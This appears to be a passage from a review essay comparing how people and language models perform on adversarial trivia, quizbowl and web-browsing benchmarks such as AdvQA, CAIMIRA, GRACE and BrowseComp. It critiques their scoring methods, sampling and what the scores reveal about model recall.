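The researchers compared their own set, AdvQA, with three others. Wallace and colleagues collected TrickMe, Bamboogle contains two-step questions, and FM2 contains claims to mark true or false.

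| Set | Average margin | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

A margin of 0.17 means that skilled people were 17 percentage points more likely than skilled models to be right. One AdvQA question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for. People answered Putin, while GPT-4 answered "Russia", which suggests that it identified the country but didn't go on to find the president.

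TrickMe had the highest score of the four when the researchers used only models from 2020, but its score fell sharply as they added newer ones. AdvQA's score fell the least, but the newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so it may also have fallen sharply since then.

The differences between sets also depend on who answered the questions. Some of AdvQA's human answers came from eight teams of trivia experts, whereas Bamboogle's came from paid online workers. The sample human answer to "Who directed the highest grossing film?" is "No idea". If the expert teams had answered Bamboogle's questions, its margin might not have been negative.

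AdvQA also shows how much checking such questions need. Its writers knew trivia well and had a tool to help them, but of the 399 questions they submitted to a competition in 2023, only 182 remained after an expert editor and the players removed the poor ones. Ghosh and colleagues don't mention discarding any of ObfusQA's 768 rewordings.

### Clues that favour people

*Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) examines which clues are easier for people and which are easier for models. It compares answers that 155 players gave on a quizbowl website with those of about 70 computer systems. Each of the 3,042 test items is the opening of a question, such as its first clue or first two clues.

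Their method, CAIMIRA, replaces the single skill in item response theory with five:

P(correct) = σ((s − d) · r)

Here s lists the test-taker's five skills, d lists the question's difficulty on each, and r gives the weight of each skill for that question. The weights add up to 1. CAIMIRA estimates the weights and difficulties from the question's text, and the researchers then named the skills by examining the questions that relied on each.

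People did best on what the researchers call abductive recall. These questions typically describe events or characters in a work of fiction without naming anyone, so the player has to work out what is being described before recalling the answer. Large models such as GPT-4 Turbo did better on questions about historical events, where the link between a person and a place is clearer. An example is a question about a man killed by a crossbow bolt while besieging a named castle.

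GRACE showed a similar pattern. Models did well when a clue contained a proper name closely tied to the answer, even an obscure one, such as the protein TRF2 in a question about telomeres. They had more trouble when the writer described a piece by Ravel instead of naming it. So 2024 models probably lost so much accuracy on ObfusQA's NEI questions partly because they have real trouble with questions that leave out names, as good quiz players do to a lesser degree.

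The human advantage in CAIMIRA is probably overstated, though, because many of its "human" test-takers are groups of 5, 10 or 15 players scored by their majority answer. CAIMIRA reports that GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on the abductive questions.

The way missing answers were filled in also favours people. A player who answered correctly after the third clue was also counted as correct after the fourth, which is reasonable. But nothing was recorded for that player on the first two clues, although the player had presumably not known the answer yet. The human record on early clues therefore leaves out many players who didn't know the answer. The models had to answer every item, and the hardest abductive items mostly contain a single clue.

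The models may have had an advantage of their own because the questions had been online since 2011. This could have helped them on every kind of clue, and the researchers warn against treating the models' high scores as superhuman.

### The newest matches between people and models

Sung and colleagues commissioned 243 new questions for GRACE to avoid using old ones. Writers saw GPT-3.5's guess after each sentence and tried to keep the model from answering correctly until near the end of the question. GPT-4o was right 23% of the time after seeing 40% of the clues and 54% of the time after seeing all of them.

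Fifteen players also guessed after every clue, on 35–40 questions each. For most of each question, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more accurate than all but the best quarter of players. Yet in live matches involving 17 human teams, people generally had a better ratio of right to wrong interruptions than the models. People were mainly better at judging when they knew the answer, and only the best players were also better at finding it.

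The models' prompts were not ideal for measuring recall. They included similar questions and answers from past tournaments, which could have given the models some help. They also specified the title of a Wikipedia page as the answer format, which is odd for questions whose answers are "three" or "linear".

The most recent comparison with people appears to be *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026), which reports on two tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one type of round, a human team heard a complete question and agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers before giving its final answer.

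| Who answered | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Human team, before seeing the agents' answers | 42.8 |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4 |
| At least one of the two agents | 77.6 |
| Human team, after seeing the agents' answers | 81.7 |

By this measure the agents knew considerably more than the teams. But the teams' first answers earned no points, and the players knew help was coming, so they had little reason to think hard about them. In about half the cases they gave no first answer or were unsure of it. The writers had also designed the questions around known weaknesses of both people and AI, so 42.8% and 59.4% are weak evidence of performance on ordinary trivia.

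People still had better judgment in the rounds that allowed interruptions, where 20.0% of their interruptions were wrong, compared with 29.4% of the agents'. One agent heard about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

A contest for AI systems in July 2026 had a similar result. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the winning entry, which used the small model GPT-4.1-mini and interrupted a question only when the model's confidence in its answer was at least 90%. The entry interrupted 94.2% of the questions, some of which included images, and was right in 72.5% of those interruptions, so it answered about 68% of all the questions correctly. Its win rate compares it with the other entries, not with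 people.

No one appears to have published results of matches between quizbowl players and the leading models of late 2025 or 2026. The finding that people cope better than models with missing names therefore applies to models from about 2024, and newer ones may have caught up.

### BrowseComp

In April 2025, OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions for AI agents that search the web. The question writers start from a fact and describe it so indirectly that a search engine won't quickly find it. The questions have short answers and cover subjects including entertainment, science, history and politics.

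According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), BrowseComp's creators also confirmed that ChatGPT (with and without browsing) and an early version of OpenAI's search agent, Deep Research, could not solve the questions. A low score for these systems at launch was therefore partly a result of how OpenAI chose the questions.

The questions are meant to be hard to solve but easy to check. Someone who already has the answer can compare it with each clue in a few minutes. But another person or book might fit just as well, particularly if the clues are vague, and ruling that out could take as long as solving the question.

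By July 2025, Deep Research was superhuman on BrowseComp, according to Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) in *WebSailor*, while open models and agents scored close to zero. They attribute its advantage to people's limited memory and attention and their inability to follow many leads at once. That would mean it is better than people at searching, not that it remembers more facts.

Published BrowseComp scores often come from different questions, because running an agent on all 1,266 is expensive. *BrowseMaster* (2025) uses a random sample of 200, while *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* uses 60 questions for development and another 60 for testing. For a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way on 200 questions and 13 on 60, so small differences between such scores are not evidence that one agent is better than another.

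### Vague questions written by a program

Li and colleagues generate similar questions automatically to train search agents. Their program starts with an obscure entry from Wikidata and collects web pages about it. It extracts related entities, such as people and places, from those pages, then repeats the process for some of these entities until it has a dense network of linked facts. It picks part of the network, turns it into a question with a known answer, and makes the details vague. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name becomes "someone with the initial 'F'", and a figure becomes "a market share of less than 1%".

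A single clue in these questions may fit hundreds of things, and the agent has to find the one that fits every clue. OpenAI's o3 needed as many as 40 searches and page visits for some questions. In an ordinary two-hop question, by contrast, each description leads to one thing and the order of the steps is clear.

Li and colleagues report that human researchers couldn't solve these questions within about two hours. They present this as a sign of difficulty, but it also means people can't easily tell whether a question has only one answer. One of the two questions they print asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital. The answer given is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which looks like a mistake. Quizbowl players would have objected to such a question.

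Training on questions like these raised the BrowseComp scores of Li and colleagues' agents. The agents could have improved by learning how to search, without learning any more of the facts that BrowseComp tests.

### Why browsing scores say little about recall

Suppose 8,000 people could be the answer to a question, and each of three unrelated clues fits one in 20. The first clue leaves 400 people, the second leaves 20 and the third leaves one. An agent with a browser can look up lists of candidates and check them. A model without a browser would have to generate the candidates itself and recall the right details about each. It might fail even if it has stored every relevant fact about the right person, because it never generates that person's name as a candidate.

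The model may also never have learned the facts. BrowseComp's writers look for information that is hard to find, and a model may not have learned a fact that appears on only one obscure page. ObfusQA includes plainly worded base questions, which give some indication of what a model knows, but BrowseComp includes only the obscured versions. A failure without browsing therefore doesn't show whether the model forgot the facts or never knew them.

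Success with browsing is no better evidence of recall, because the agent may have read the answer on a web page. The same is true of much plainer questions, such as those in SimpleQA Verified, when a model can search. Memory can still help an agent that browses, for example by suggesting a name to look up, but the final score doesn't show when this happened. Researchers could get some idea by checking the agent's search history to see whether it searched for the answer by name before any page had mentioned it.

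A correct answer without browsing is more informative, because the answers are rarely easy to guess. Unless the question has leaked into the training data, the model has probably recalled at least some of the facts. To learn from the failures, researchers could write a plain question for each BrowseComp item and ask it with browsing switched off. When a model answers the plain question correctly, they could then reveal the original clues one at a time, as in quizbowl, and finish with the subject's name. This would show how much help the model needs to reach a fact it can recall when asked plainly.
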